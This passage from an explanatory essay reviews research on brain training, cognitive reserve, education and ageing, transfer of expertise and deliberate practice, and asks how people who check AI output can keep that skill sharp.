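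They explain the failure on the practical tests differently, arguing that these tests draw on several mental abilities at once, while training benefits only the ability trained. That is a fair defence of the trial, but it doesn't support the idea that brain training improves reasoning in general, because tasks such as checking whether an AI has misread a contract also draw on several abilities at once. Two of the trial's investigators and a colleague wrote more bluntly in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (Gross, Rebok and Boot, 2019) that cognitive training "usually fails to demonstrate transfer" to untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

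### Dementia after twenty years

In February 2026, ACTIVE made headlines for its findings on dementia. In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) matched 2,021 of the participants to claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, to see who had been diagnosed with dementia by the end of 2019. Almost half of the untrained group had.

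The next table shows the rate of diagnosis in each group relative to the untrained group, with 95% confidence intervals. A figure of 0.75 means the rate was 25% lower. The last two columns include only people who completed at least eight of the ten initial sessions, because only they could be chosen for booster sessions.

| Training | Everyone assigned to it | Assigned boosters | Not assigned boosters |
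|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) | 0.84 (0.66–1.06) |
| Reasoning | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |
| Speed | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

Only speed training with boosters had a statistically significant effect. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the statistician Baptiste Leurent called the evidence questionable. The comparisons in the first column are properly randomised, and none is significant. The comparisons with boosters are less fair, because the trained people had to be well enough to finish at least eight sessions, while the untrained group included everyone. If researchers make six comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, they also have a good chance of finding a significant effect by luck.

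Coe and colleagues have a partial answer. The trial assigned boosters at random among eligible participants, which allows a fair comparison within the speed-trained group. Those assigned boosters had a 19% lower rate of diagnosis than eligible people who weren't, but the result is borderline, with an interval from 34% lower to no difference. Coe and colleagues also say that boosters were always part of the trial's design, and that their preregistration, the public plan for the analysis, omitted boosters by mistake. One of the researchers, Karlene Ball, owns stock in Posit Science, which sells the speed training.

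An earlier analysis found 29% less dementia in the speed group after ten years, a barely significant result (*p* = 0.049), according to *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*. That analysis identified dementia partly from the trial's own interviews and tests. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to brain training for dementia*, the psychiatrist Sujoy Mukerjee considered the lack of a robust diagnosis its biggest drawback. Medicare claims are an improvement because doctors outside the trial made the diagnoses. But with those claims and ten more years of follow-up, the reduction for the whole speed group was 13% and not significant.

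The three kinds of training did almost equally well in the first column, so those results don't support the many reports that presented speed training as the kind that works. Even among people assigned boosters, the intervals for speed and reasoning overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

If the difference is real, it weakens the hope that practising reasoning would protect people. Coe and colleagues suggest that speed training may have worked better because it adapted to each person and built a skill through repetition, whereas the memory and reasoning groups learned explicit strategies. Checking an argument takes highly conscious thought, but the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the research, said in *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) that the successful training engaged "mostly unconscious, rather than conscious,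 thinking".

Supporters of speed training can point to other benefits. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a report on a more recent trial, lists 48% fewer at-fault car crashes and 31% fewer falls among people at high risk. Faster visual attention would plausibly help a driver, so the crash result is more believable than most claims of far transfer. The new trial itself used brain scans to look for changes in a system involved in attention, and even a clear change there wouldn't show that anyone reasons better.

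### What a healthy adult can expect

People over 65 who are mainly worried about dementia have some reason to try speed training, with refreshers in later years, because it might delay a diagnosis and seems to do no harm. But Susan Kohlhaas of Alzheimer's Research UK, responding to the 2026 result for the Science Media Centre, said that the strongest evidence is still for staying physically active, looking after one's heart and keeping up with other people. Whether a mentally active life builds cognitive reserve is a separate question from whether these exercises work.

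A healthy adult who wants to keep reasoning well has much less reason to buy a brain-training app. The subscription is cheap, but half an hour a day on the n-back takes time she could spend working through a difficult argument or checking someone's figures. She would probably improve at whichever she practised, but there is little evidence that the n-back would help with the other two.

The ACTIVE trial is somewhat encouraging about how long the gains from training last. Its reasoning group practiced letter and word series for ten to twelve hours, with a few booster sessions for some participants, and was still slightly better at them than the untrained control group ten years later. If the gains from practice at finding flaws in arguments lasted even five years, the practice would be worth doing for that skill alone.

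## Does a mentally active life protect the mind?

Mentally active people tend to do better than inactive people on tests of memory and reasoning in old age. Most of the evidence suggests that this is because they had more ability to start with, not because they lose it more slowly. A recent study of German adults gives more reason to hope that people can keep their skills by using them, but its result depends on a statistical correction that may be misleading.

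### What cognitive reserve means

Two people's brains can shrink by the same amount, yet one starts missing appointments while the other still runs a business. Researchers proposed cognitive reserve to explain such differences. Yaakov Stern (2025), in *A framework for concepts of reserve and resilience in aging*, defines it as a property of the brain that lets people perform better than expected given the brain changes caused by age, injury or disease.

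Stern distinguishes cognitive reserve from two other advantages. Brain reserve is the physical state of the brain at a given time, including its size. Someone with a large brain may be able to lose more tissue before she has trouble. Brain maintenance is how well that tissue is preserved over the years, which varies from person to person. So an 80-year-old might have a good memory because her brain was always large (brain reserve), because it has barely shrunk (brain maintenance), or because she copes unusually well with the shrinkage (cognitive reserve).

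Researchers can't observe reserve directly. In slides for the American Geriatrics Society, Stern lists what they need to infer it: a measure of damage or change in the brain, a measure of its effect on the person, and a factor that alters the relationship between the two. That factor is usually education. In 1992, Stern and colleagues found that among people whose Alzheimer's disease was equally severe, degeneration in the brain still varied with education. The usual interpretation, according to *Cognitive Reserve and Related Constructs*, is that people with more education can withstand more damage before they show symptoms.

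Other common stand-ins for reserve are a complex job, speaking two languages and mentally stimulating hobbies. *Mechanisms and Impact of Cognitive Reserve in Normal Aging and Alzheimer's Disease* points out that these overlap, because children from better-off families tend to get more schooling and then better jobs. Stand-ins also make it easy to argue in a circle. If researchers measure reserve by counting years of school, they can't use the same count to show that school builds reserve.

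### A higher start or a slower decline

Suppose people begin to need help with daily life when their score on a test of thinking falls to 40. A woman who scores 70 at the age of 60 and loses 2 points a year will need help at 75. Mental activity could delay this in two ways. It could have raised her score to 80 by the age of 60, or it could slow her loss to 1.5 points a year.

| Age | Inactive | Active: higher start | Active: slower decline |
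|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| 80 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

Either way, she reaches 40 at age 80 instead of 75, so a later diagnosis of dementia doesn't show that activity slows decline. To find out, researchers have to check whether the gap between active and inactive people grows with age. In the table, the higher start gives a constant lead of 10 points, while the slower decline gives a lead that grows from 0 at 60 to 5 at 70 and 10 at 80.

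Timothy Salthouse (2006), in *Mental Exercise and Mental Aging*, looked for evidence that the gap between mentally active and less active people grows with age, and rarely found it. He pooled data on 1,021 adults and compared the quarter who did the most crosswords, about 10 hours a week, with the quarter who did the fewest, about one hour. Older people reasoned less well than younger ones by about the same amount in both groups. Architects were better than other people at imagining how a folded sheet of paper would look, but accuracy was 4.4% lower per decade of age in both groups. Elderly professors also showed the usual decline, in a study where many reported doing 60 hours or more of scholarly work a week despite being officially retired.

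Most of these comparisons looked at people of different ages at one point in time, and those people also grew up in different periods. Salthouse acknowledges that the comparisons could have missed small effects. But a later British study in the BMJ reached a similar conclusion. According to the Star Tribune, people who had spent their lives solving problems probably started declining from a higher level but declined about as fast as everyone else.

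If people who do a mental activity think better than those who don't, that doesn't show the activity improved their thinking. Bridge players tend to do better than other people on tests of thinking. Bridge may have strengthened their minds, but people may also need a certain level of mental ability to enjoy bridge, and those who start to lose track of the cards may stop playing.

Salthouse found much the same pattern in physical exercise. Maximal oxygen uptake, the standard measure of fitness, falls by about 1% a year from its peak. Older adults who train for about 25 weeks can raise it by an average of 23%. Yet in two meta-analyses, fitness was related to age at least as strongly in people who exercised as in people who didn't, and in one the decline was steeper among those who exercised, probably because people train less as they get older. Exercise is still well worth doing, because at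 1% a year, a gain of 23% would make up for about two decades of ageing for as long as the person kept it.

The sociologist Carmi Schooler disagreed with Salthouse. His team had interviewed the same people in 1964, 1974 and 1994. They found that demanding work and leisure made people more intellectually flexible, and that flexible people took on more demanding activities. Salthouse objected that the measure of flexibility relied partly on interviewers' ratings and was almost unrelated to age, so it might not capture what people lose as they get older. In a reply, *Use It—and Keep It, Longer, Probably*, Schooler questioned Salthouse's reasoning and review of the literature and argued, without claiming certainty, that using an ability often delays losing it.

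### Schooling

Education is the best-studied kind of mental activity, because nearly every survey asks about it. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found that people with five more years of education, roughly what a university degree adds, score about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher on tests of thinking. But their scores typically fall almost as much between the ages of 60 and 80 as those of people without the degree. The difference in decline is about 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.05 at the upper end of the estimate, which is tiny compared with the 0.8 to 1 standard deviations by which memory falls over those two decades.

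Fjell, Rogeberg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging*, using more than 400,000 memory scores from 170,795 people over 50 in 33 countries. In the main survey, people tried to recall ten words immediately after hearing them and again five minutes later. Compared with people who had finished upper secondary school, the most educated had 55% higher odds of remembering a word, and those with no education had 46% lower odds. More education slowed the yearly decline in these odds by less than half a percentage point, which would add up to only about 10% over 20 years.

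In a smaller group who also had brain scans, memory fell by 0.20 standard deviations per decade in the more educated half and 0.26 in the less educated half. That is nearly a quarter less decline, but the difference would take about 55 years to produce a gap as large as the 0.33 standard deviations that already separated the two halves.

Fjell and colleagues also used the scans to test cognitive reserve in something close to Stern's sense. If education helps people cope with brain shrinkage, educated people should lose less memory for a given loss of tissue. They seemed to lose about as much as less educated people. The two groups' brains also shrank at almost the same rate, so education did little for brain maintenance. However, the researchers excluded people with cognitive impairment or neurological disorders, and Stern developed the idea of reserve largely to explain differences between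 people with Alzheimer's disease, so education might help people tolerate that disease without helping them tolerate normal ageing.

Some of the educated group's head start must come from selection, meaning that able children stay in school longer. In research reviewed by Lövdén and colleagues, intelligence scores between the ages of 3 and 10 correlated at 0.42 with how much education people eventually got. Fjell and colleagues found that educated people also have more space inside their skulls. That space depends mostly on growth in childhood, so a university course can't have caused the difference. Genes may contribute to both education and later ability. In *Co-Twin Control Models Indicate Genetic Confounding Between Education and Longitudinal Changes*, Finkel, Ericsson and colleagues (2025) compared twins in nine long-running studies and reported that genes account for at least part of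 the link between education and cognitive ageing.

Schooling seems to raise ability as well. Pupils whose governments made them stay in school longer have scored higher on tests of memory and intelligence, and Fjell and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit can last for decades. These pupils didn't choose the extra schooling, so selection is a much less likely explanation.

In one pooled analysis that Lövdén and colleagues cite, people with little education were almost twice as likely to develop dementia as people with more. A higher starting level of ability is enough to explain why educated people get dementia later. Doctors diagnose dementia when someone's thinking has become too poor for everyday life, so if two people decline at the same rate, the one who began with more ability will be diagnosed later.

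It may also explain why educated people with dementia often deteriorate faster, a finding that helped make cognitive reserve popular. The usual account is that reserve hides the damage until it is severe. Lövdén and colleagues think the way researchers select participants could produce the same pattern in the years just before a diagnosis. Suppose a study includes only people who develop dementia by the age of 80. Someone who began with high ability would have to decline faster to qualify than someone who began with modest ability. The educated people in the sample would therefore have declined unusually fast, even if education had no effect on the speed of decline. Educated people also tend to be older at diagnosis, and decline speeds up with age.

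### Using skills at work and after retirement

Education mostly ends in early adulthood, so these results aren't evidence of what happens to people who keep using a skill at 50. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) has more direct evidence, from literacy and numeracy tests that 3,263 German adults took twice, about three and a half years apart. On average, literacy improved until age 46 and numeracy until 41.

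The researchers then divided the 2,497 employed participants by how often they did tasks such as reading memos or working out a budget, at work or at home. The half who did these tasks less often began to lose skill in their mid-thirties. The half who did them more often showed no average decline up to 65, the oldest age in the study. Occupation didn't explain the difference, since among white-collar workers over 40, only those who did these tasks more often improved.

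People reported their habits at the first test, so a later loss of skill can't have caused those habits. But people who often use their skills may differ in other ways that protect them. People who drank more alcohol also kept their skills longer, but they read and calculated more too. When Hanushek and colleagues considered drinking, health, sport and skill use together, skill use was still linked to keeping skills longer, but drinking wasn't. That is reassuring, though they had no measure of many other differences between people.

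A more serious reason for doubt is that people who get an unusually high score have probably had some good luck and will tend to do worse next time. Hanushek and colleagues corrected for this, and their result depends on the correction. Without it, frequent users seem to lose numeracy after 40, and infrequent users decline much less.

They argue that frequent users need the correction because their scores are above average. But if we group people by how often they read rather than by their scores, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out within each group. Suppose frequent readers score 110 on both tests and other people score 90 on both. If the correction treats part of each group's distance from the overall average of 100 as luck, it might change the first scores to 108 and 92. The frequent readers would then seem to have gained 2 points and the others to have lost 2, although neither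 group had changed.

Lövdén and colleagues describe a similar problem in older research on education. When researchers adjusted for an imprecise first score, educated people could appear to decline more slowly even if they didn't. This might help explain why Hanushek and colleagues found such large differences by education. In their German data, graduates' literacy improved relative to other workers' by about 0.057 standard deviations a year, or more than half a standard deviation in a decade. The research on older people finds almost no such difference. The ages and tests differed, so both results could be right, but the German result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

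Retirement is another way to study disuse, because many people give up demanding work all at once. Dylan Wint, a neurologist quoted in Cleveland Clinic's *Why 'Mental Exercise' is Important for Brain Health* (2026), says there is evidence that the longer people keep working, the better their brains do in the long run. But people may also retire because their memory is failing.

In *Mental Retirement*, the economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis (2010) tried to get around this problem by comparing the United States, England and 11 other European countries. Pension rules affect when people retire, but individuals don't choose the rules. People in their early sixties had worse memories in countries whose rules encouraged earlier retirement, which suggested that retirement itself impaired memory. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello replied in 2013 that people in countries with later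 pension ages also tended to have more schooling. When they accounted for schooling, much of the apparent effect of retirement disappeared.

### Courses, hobbies and computers

Voluntary mental training would often mean taking up something new in adulthood. Bloomberg, Sabia and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive decline before and after mid-to-late-life continuing education in England*, compared 2,069 people over 50 who took a formal course with people who took none but were similar in age, sex, education and test scores. This comparison helps address reverse causation, the possibility that a good memory leads people to take courses.

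The two groups declined at similar rates before and after the courses. Over the next eight years, the difference in memory decline was 0.026 standard deviations for people who reported a course at one interview and 0.015 for those who reported courses at several. Either difference could easily be due to chance, and the margins of error make a benefit larger than about 0.04 unlikely. But any formal course or training in the past year counted. Some people may have done only a day of safety training at work, so a demanding course could still help.

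The Synapse trial tested more demanding activities. Denise Park's team (2014) assigned older adults to learn digital photography, quilting or both for about 16 hours a week over three months. Other groups spent the time socialising or doing easy activities such as word games. Memory improved more among the people learning new skills. Because the team assigned the activities, this is better evidence of cause and effect than surveys of people's hobbies. However, the trial showed better memory after three months; it did not show slower decline or better reasoning. Few people with jobs could also find 16 hours a week for this kind of training.

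Older people who use computers and phones seem to decline less mentally than those who don't, the opposite of what we might expect if using technology caused decline. Benge and Scullin (2025) pooled 57 studies covering 411,430 adults over 50. According to *Pandora's box*, a summary of their work, people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment and declined more slowly, even after adjustment for social, economic and health differences. Margondai and colleagues say this favours the idea of a "technological reserve" over "digital dementia".

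Reverse causation is a particular problem here because using a website requires some of the abilities that dementia damages. In *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, older Americans who stopped shopping online lost memory faster than others, although the result was barely statistically significant. It seems more likely that people with failing memories gave up on passwords and checkout pages than that online shopping had protected their memories.

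Even if technology protects older people, the finding may not extend to AI. Most of these people learned to read, write and reason before they owned a computer, and learning to use one may have been good mental exercise. A teenager who has a chatbot write her essays is still developing those skills, and may get less exercise from using it.

### How much mental exercise is enough?

Wint says there are no established recommendations for mental exercise, but suggests choosing activities that feel challenging, such as reading, puzzles or learning a language.

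Researchers would struggle to recommend an amount of mental activity because they have no unit of mental effort. Salthouse tried to make one by asking more than 1,200 adults how many hours a week they spent on 22 activities and how demanding each one was, from 1 for sleeping to 5 for filling in a tax form. Several people reported a total of more than 168 hours a week. Crosswords had an average rating of 3.9 and television 2.0, and driving a car was rated slightly more demanding than reading a novel.

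Salthouse multiplied each person's hours by the ratings and added up the results. The total was only weakly related to test scores, and people with high totals showed no less decline with age. One difficulty is that a task's demands depend on who is doing it. A crossword that is routine for a retired editor may be hard for her neighbour, and may become harder for the editor as she ages.

Salthouse still recommends acting as though mental exercise works. Many of the activities are fun, he found no evidence that they do any harm, and people who can still do them know that they haven't lost the ability.

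### Dementia and faulty arguments

A higher level of ability helps protect against dementia even if it doesn't slow decline, because people can lose more before they need help. Education in youth seems to provide some of this protection. If pupils learn less because they let AI do their homework, they may start to decline from a lower level decades later, though nobody has followed such pupils long enough to know.

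Keeping a specific skill is a different problem from avoiding dementia. Someone with no sign of dementia can still fail to notice that a report on a new drug compared healthy volunteers with hospital patients. Noticing this takes far more ability than living independently does, and a particular kind of ability. The crossword enthusiasts Salthouse studied had no special protection against declining reasoning, so keeping mentally active in general may do little to preserve the ability to spot bad arguments.

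Another difference is that research on ageing follows changes over decades, whereas unused skills can fade within months. A 45-year-old auditor who lets AI check every invoice could get worse at spotting a suspicious one long before age has much effect on her mind, and her degree and weekend crosswords might not prevent it.

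## Does expertise in one field carry over to others?

Expertise carries over to tasks that use the same knowledge or methods, but mastering one difficult subject does little to improve a person's thinking in unrelated ones. An auditor who wants to stay good at spotting suspicious invoices would do better to practise on invoices than to take up chess.

### Latin, geometry and shared elements

For centuries, schools taught Latin and geometry partly because teachers believed that these subjects trained the mind. Few pupils would ever need to decline a Latin noun, but the effort was supposed to strengthen their memory, attention and reasoning for whatever they did later. Chiang's belief that essay writing builds skills for any job is a modern version of this idea, and so is Karpathy's view of physics.

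In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested whether practising one task improves performance even on very similar ones. They had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*, and tested them before and after on related tasks, such as marking misspelled words. In another experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. Their guesses became much more accurate with practice, though all but one person improved less on other shapes than on similar rectangles.

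The skill could be even narrower. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for areas of 42. That person made only ten guesses at each size, so this jump alone could be luck. But four of the six sets of results that the researchers checked had far too many such jumps for luck to explain.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks share "identical elements". For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can use that knowledge to judge the area of a triangle. The one exception in the area experiment, subject "Be.", had noticed a tendency to guess too low and corrected for it whatever the shape. On this account, Latin helps with Spanish because the two languages share many roots, but it won't help a lawyer find a loophole in a lease.

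One weakness of the theory is that an "element" can be almost anything, from a single word to a habit of doubting one's first impression, so when practice at one task improves another, it is easy to find a shared element afterwards. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that the experiments measured only how well people did the second task, not how fast they could learn it. An accountant might judge her first drug trial no better than anyone else would, but learn faster and be much better than others by her tenth.

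### How far is far?

According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some researchers think transfer is very hard to find and others think it is everywhere. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attribute much of this disagreement to researchers comparing "apples and oranges", because a new task can differ from the trained one in several ways at once. They list nine such differences, six of which concern the setting. The table applies those six to someone who has taken a course on finding flaws in reports of drug trials.

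| What can differ | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another drug trial | A forecast of house prices |
| Physical context | The same classroom | A busy office |
| Time | The next day | Three years later |
| Function | An exam | Deciding whether to license a drug |
| Social context | Alone, as on the course | In a meeting with impatient colleagues |
| Modality | A written report | A spoken presentation |

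The other three concern what she learned: how specific the skill is, which aspect of her performance should change, and how much she has to remember for herself. The last of these is a common difficulty. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, explains that students often know a concept but don't realise that it applies to the problem in front of them. A reviewer who can define sampling bias when an examiner asks may still not think of it when she reads an AI's tidy summary of a customer survey.

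Staying within one subject doesn't guarantee that training will carry over to the job. A chapter on training from the US National Academies warns that people can do well in training and then fail at work, where there may be more noise, more stress or a wider range of cases. For the same reason, Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to look for a single effect size for far transfer.

### Deliberate practice

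Even if practising one skill does little for others, it can make people extremely good at that skill. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) is the best-known account of how this happens. It distinguishes deliberate practice, which is designed specifically to improve performance, from work, which people do for a reward, and play, which they do for enjoyment. Learners need to make an effort, work on a task that suits what they already know, get immediate feedback, and try again. Without adequate feedback, even highly motivated people barely improve.

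Work usually offers little of this. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, he could have several hundred attempts. Mistakes at work also have consequences, so people stick to methods they already trust and can perform well below their potential for years. Ericsson and colleagues cite typesetters with about ten years of experience who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once they could earn a performance bonus.

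Someone who checks AI output all day in the hope of keeping her judgement, but is never told which errors she missed, may get faster at approving the output without getting any better at checking it.

Ericsson and colleagues also argued that deliberate practice isn't enjoyable in itself and that people can sustain it for only a limited time each day, which could be a problem for voluntary training. But violin students rated practising alone at 7.2 out of 10 for enjoyment in the 1993 research and 7.3 in a later replication, slightly above the average for all their activities. These students had chosen to devote their lives to the violin, though, so other people may enjoy practice less.

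### The student who remembered 80 digits

Ericsson's interest in practice grew out of an earlier experiment with a single student, Steve Faloon, whom he describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a typical undergraduate. Chase and Ericsson (*Skilled Memory*, 1980) read random digits aloud to him at one per second and asked him to repeat them in order. If he got them right, the next sequence was one digit longer, and if not, one shorter. Faloon began with a normal span of about 7 digits. After more than 250 hours in the laboratory over two years, he could repeat about 80.

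For the first four days Faloon repeated the digits to himself, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. The next day his score jumped. He was a good long-distance runner and had begun to hear the digits as running times. The sequence 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he added other codes for groups that couldn't be times, so 896 became 89.6 years old, a very old man, and 1943 became a date near the end of the Second World War.

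Chase and Ericsson tested this explanation by changing the digits. When they gave him sequences that he couldn't easily turn into running times, his average span fell from about 16 to 13. When they gave him sequences made up entirely of running times, it rose from about 15 to 19.5.

They also found several signs that his short-term memory, which holds a few items for a few seconds, was no larger than before. He hardly ever put more than four digits in a group, and he lost track of the order if he had more than about four groups. He got around this by sorting the groups into clusters, which helped him locate each one. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before answering, he lost little except the last few digits, so he must have stored the rest in long-term memory. By the end of the training, he could recall more than 90% of a session's digits afterward, compared with almost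 none at first.

The clearest evidence came when the researchers replaced the digits with consonants. After three months of practice with digits, he could remember about six letters, which is normal. He could not link a string such as R, K, T and M to famous times.

Faloon's case shows one kind of transfer. His knowledge of running helped him with an unrelated task, but only because he found a way to turn digits into running times. Other people can learn similar methods. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, researchers taught two people with average memories to code digits as historical dates or objects and place them along an imagined route.

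Experts in more useful fields also seem to rely on stored patterns. A chess master who sees a position for five seconds can put nearly all 32 pieces back in place, while a novice remembers three or four. But when researchers arrange the pieces at random, experts do no better than other people, according to Ericsson and colleagues. An experienced auditor may similarly see at a glance that a company's sales and stock levels are inconsistent, but that skill won't help her notice that a drug trial lost most of its sickest patients.

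### How much does practice explain?

Ericsson and colleagues claimed that differences in practice largely account for how good people eventually become. To test this, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies of 11,135 people and measured how much of the variation in performance was associated with hours of practice. At 100%, a person's hours would predict their performance exactly, and at 0%, the hours would not help predict it at all. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) give slightly corrected figures in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

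| Variation in performance explained by practice | 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions rests on only seven results from 321 people, so it is weak evidence against training professionals to check AI. A more troubling finding is that practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency. Checking AI output may be closer to the emergency, since the reviewer doesn't know what kind of mistake to expect, or whether there is one.

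These percentages don't measure how much practice helps any one person. Suppose a thousand people had trained on recalling digits for 250 hours, as Faloon did, and ended up with spans between 20 and 80. Practice would have caused all of their improvement, but it couldn't explain why their spans differed, because they had all practiced for the same time. Hambrick and colleagues make the same distinction and accept that training can produce massive gains. For a reviewer who wants to stay competent, those gains matter more than whether she could outperform a colleague who trained equally hard.

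Differences in how much practice people need matter to an employer who needs many competent reviewers. In a survey of chess players that Hambrick and colleagues cite, one player reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another needed more than 23,000. If learning to check AI's work is anything like learning chess, an hour a week may be plenty for some people and far too little for others.

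Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that the 2014 analysis had counted many activities that weren't deliberate practice. They reserve that term for individual training under a qualified teacher. They call practice that people design for themselves "purposeful", and merely doing the activity, including as a job, "naive". When they kept only the results that met their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice, it explained 29% of the variation in performance. After they corrected for errors in measuring practice and performance, the figure was 61%.

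The higher figure depends heavily on that correction, which more than doubles the original result. Hambrick and colleagues also point out that Ericsson's definition had shifted over the years, sometimes requiring a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowing the learner to do so. In an earlier reply, Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some he had previously cited as support and several he had helped to write. Still, it is reasonable to think that an hour of well-designed practice is worth more than an hour of half-hearted practice, and a count of hours will miss that difference.

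### The violinists again

The most famous evidence for deliberate practice came from 30 violin students in Berlin. Ericsson and colleagues asked them how much they had practised alone at each age, and found that the better groups had practised more. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time, neither the students nor the interviewers knew who was in which group, so they couldn't bias the estimates to fit the theory.

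| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones, and possibly less, though the difference could be due to chance. Both groups had practised about twice as much as the least accomplished group. Skill group accounted for 26% of the variation in practice hours, compared with 48% in Berlin. Teacher-designed practice predicted skill no better than practising alone did, which is a problem for the stricter definition that counts only teacher-designed practice.

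Thirty-nine students is a small sample, and people don't accurately remember how much they practised at age nine. In both cities, students overestimated even their current practice, compared with their diaries. But the replication fits the larger pattern. Becoming a very good violinist seems to require thousands of hours of practice, and something else, such as talent or better teaching, helps determine who becomes the best.

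### Chess and music lessons

Chess and music are good tests of whether demanding practice trains the mind in general, because both require concentration and memory, and chess also requires planning. Chess players and musicians often do well on tests of thinking, but this may be because clever children are more likely to take up these activities and stick with them. Musicians also don't always do better. *Music Training, and the Ability of Musicians to Harmonize* cites one experiment in which musicians were no better than other people at switching between tasks, and worse at naming the colour of a word's ink when the word spelled a different colour.

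A better test is to give lessons to some children and not to others. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled experiments like this on chess, music and working memory training. They chose children because training is most likely to improve minds that are still developing. Chess and music lessons seemed to bring small to moderate benefits for school results and mental abilities, but the effects were smaller in better-designed experiments. They concluded that training in one field rarely improves skills in distant ones.

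As in studies of brain-training apps, the results depend heavily on what the control group does. A visiting chess coach brings novelty and enthusiasm as well as chess, so the comparison class should have an equally enthusiastic visitor who teaches something else, such as drama.

The measured benefit of music training depends on how studies are designed. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* reports that a meta-analysis of 38 studies with 3,085 participants found an average benefit of 0.16 standard deviations. For intelligence and memory, the benefit was about 0.35, according to *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity*. But in studies that randomly assigned children and gave the control group another activity, the average effect was around zero.

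*Cognitive enrichment through art* objects that Sala and Gobet combined very different kinds of music lesson, and that only a minority of the programmes taught children to play an instrument. The objection is fair, because a term of group drumming may do less than two years of piano lessons. It is also close to Barnett and Ceci's complaint about single effect sizes. Román-Caballero and colleagues then looked only at learning an instrument and found a benefit, with an effect size of 0.26.

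Even this more favourable analysis offers little support for the idea that music trains the mind in general. Children who learned an instrument improved in literacy, short-term memory, spatial skills and executive function, the ability to control one's attention and actions. Some of these gains make sense if music shares elements with other tasks, as reading a score and reading a sentence both involve turning symbols into sounds in the right order. The children did not improve in general intelligence or mathematics, so practising mathematics is probably a better way to improve at it than learning an instrument.

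### What to practise for checking AI

None of this research tested people on AI output, but it suggests that reviewers should practise on the kind of work they check. A lawyer who checks AI-drafted leases, for example, could practise on ones in which someone else has already identified the mistakes. She would mark the problems she can find, see at once what she missed, and then try several more leases with the same kind of mistake. In an afternoon she could meet more errors than in months of ordinary work.

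She will also need to know a lot about leases. Faloon could remember 3492 because he knew what a fast mile was, and she can notice a missing break clause only if she knows that such a lease should have one. Drafting some leases herself would probably help her keep that knowledge. Courtroom advocacy might make her a better lawyer overall, but it has less in common with the task.

The exercises should resemble the job in other ways too. If most of the leases at work are sound, many of the practice leases should be sound, or she will learn to expect an error in every document. Some sessions should have a deadline. The exercises will also need to change when the AI does, because a new system may stop inventing clauses and start making subtler mistakes, such as using one term in two senses.

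A few habits may carry over more widely. "Be." judged every shape better after learning to correct for guessing too low, and a reviewer who discovers that she trusts confident prose too readily could allow for that when reading a lease, a budget or a medical report. But the habit would only make her check more carefully, and she would still need to know some medicine to find a mistake in the medical report.

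Someone who checks only one kind of work can manage practice this specific. But a manager who uses AI for contracts, budgets, hiring and code can't keep up serious practice in all four. She would have to choose the one or two where an error would do the most harm, and find specialists to check the rest.

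## Can sound reasoning be taught directly?

Sound reasoning can be taught directly to some extent. People can learn rules of reasoning that apply in many fields, such as distrusting small samples, and participants in several experiments applied such rules to problems quite unlike those in the lesson. The gains on hard tests are mostly modest, and few researchers have checked whether they last longer than a few months. Even modest gains would help a manager who uses AI for contracts, budgets, hiring and code, because the same rule could be useful in all four.

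### The slot machine problem

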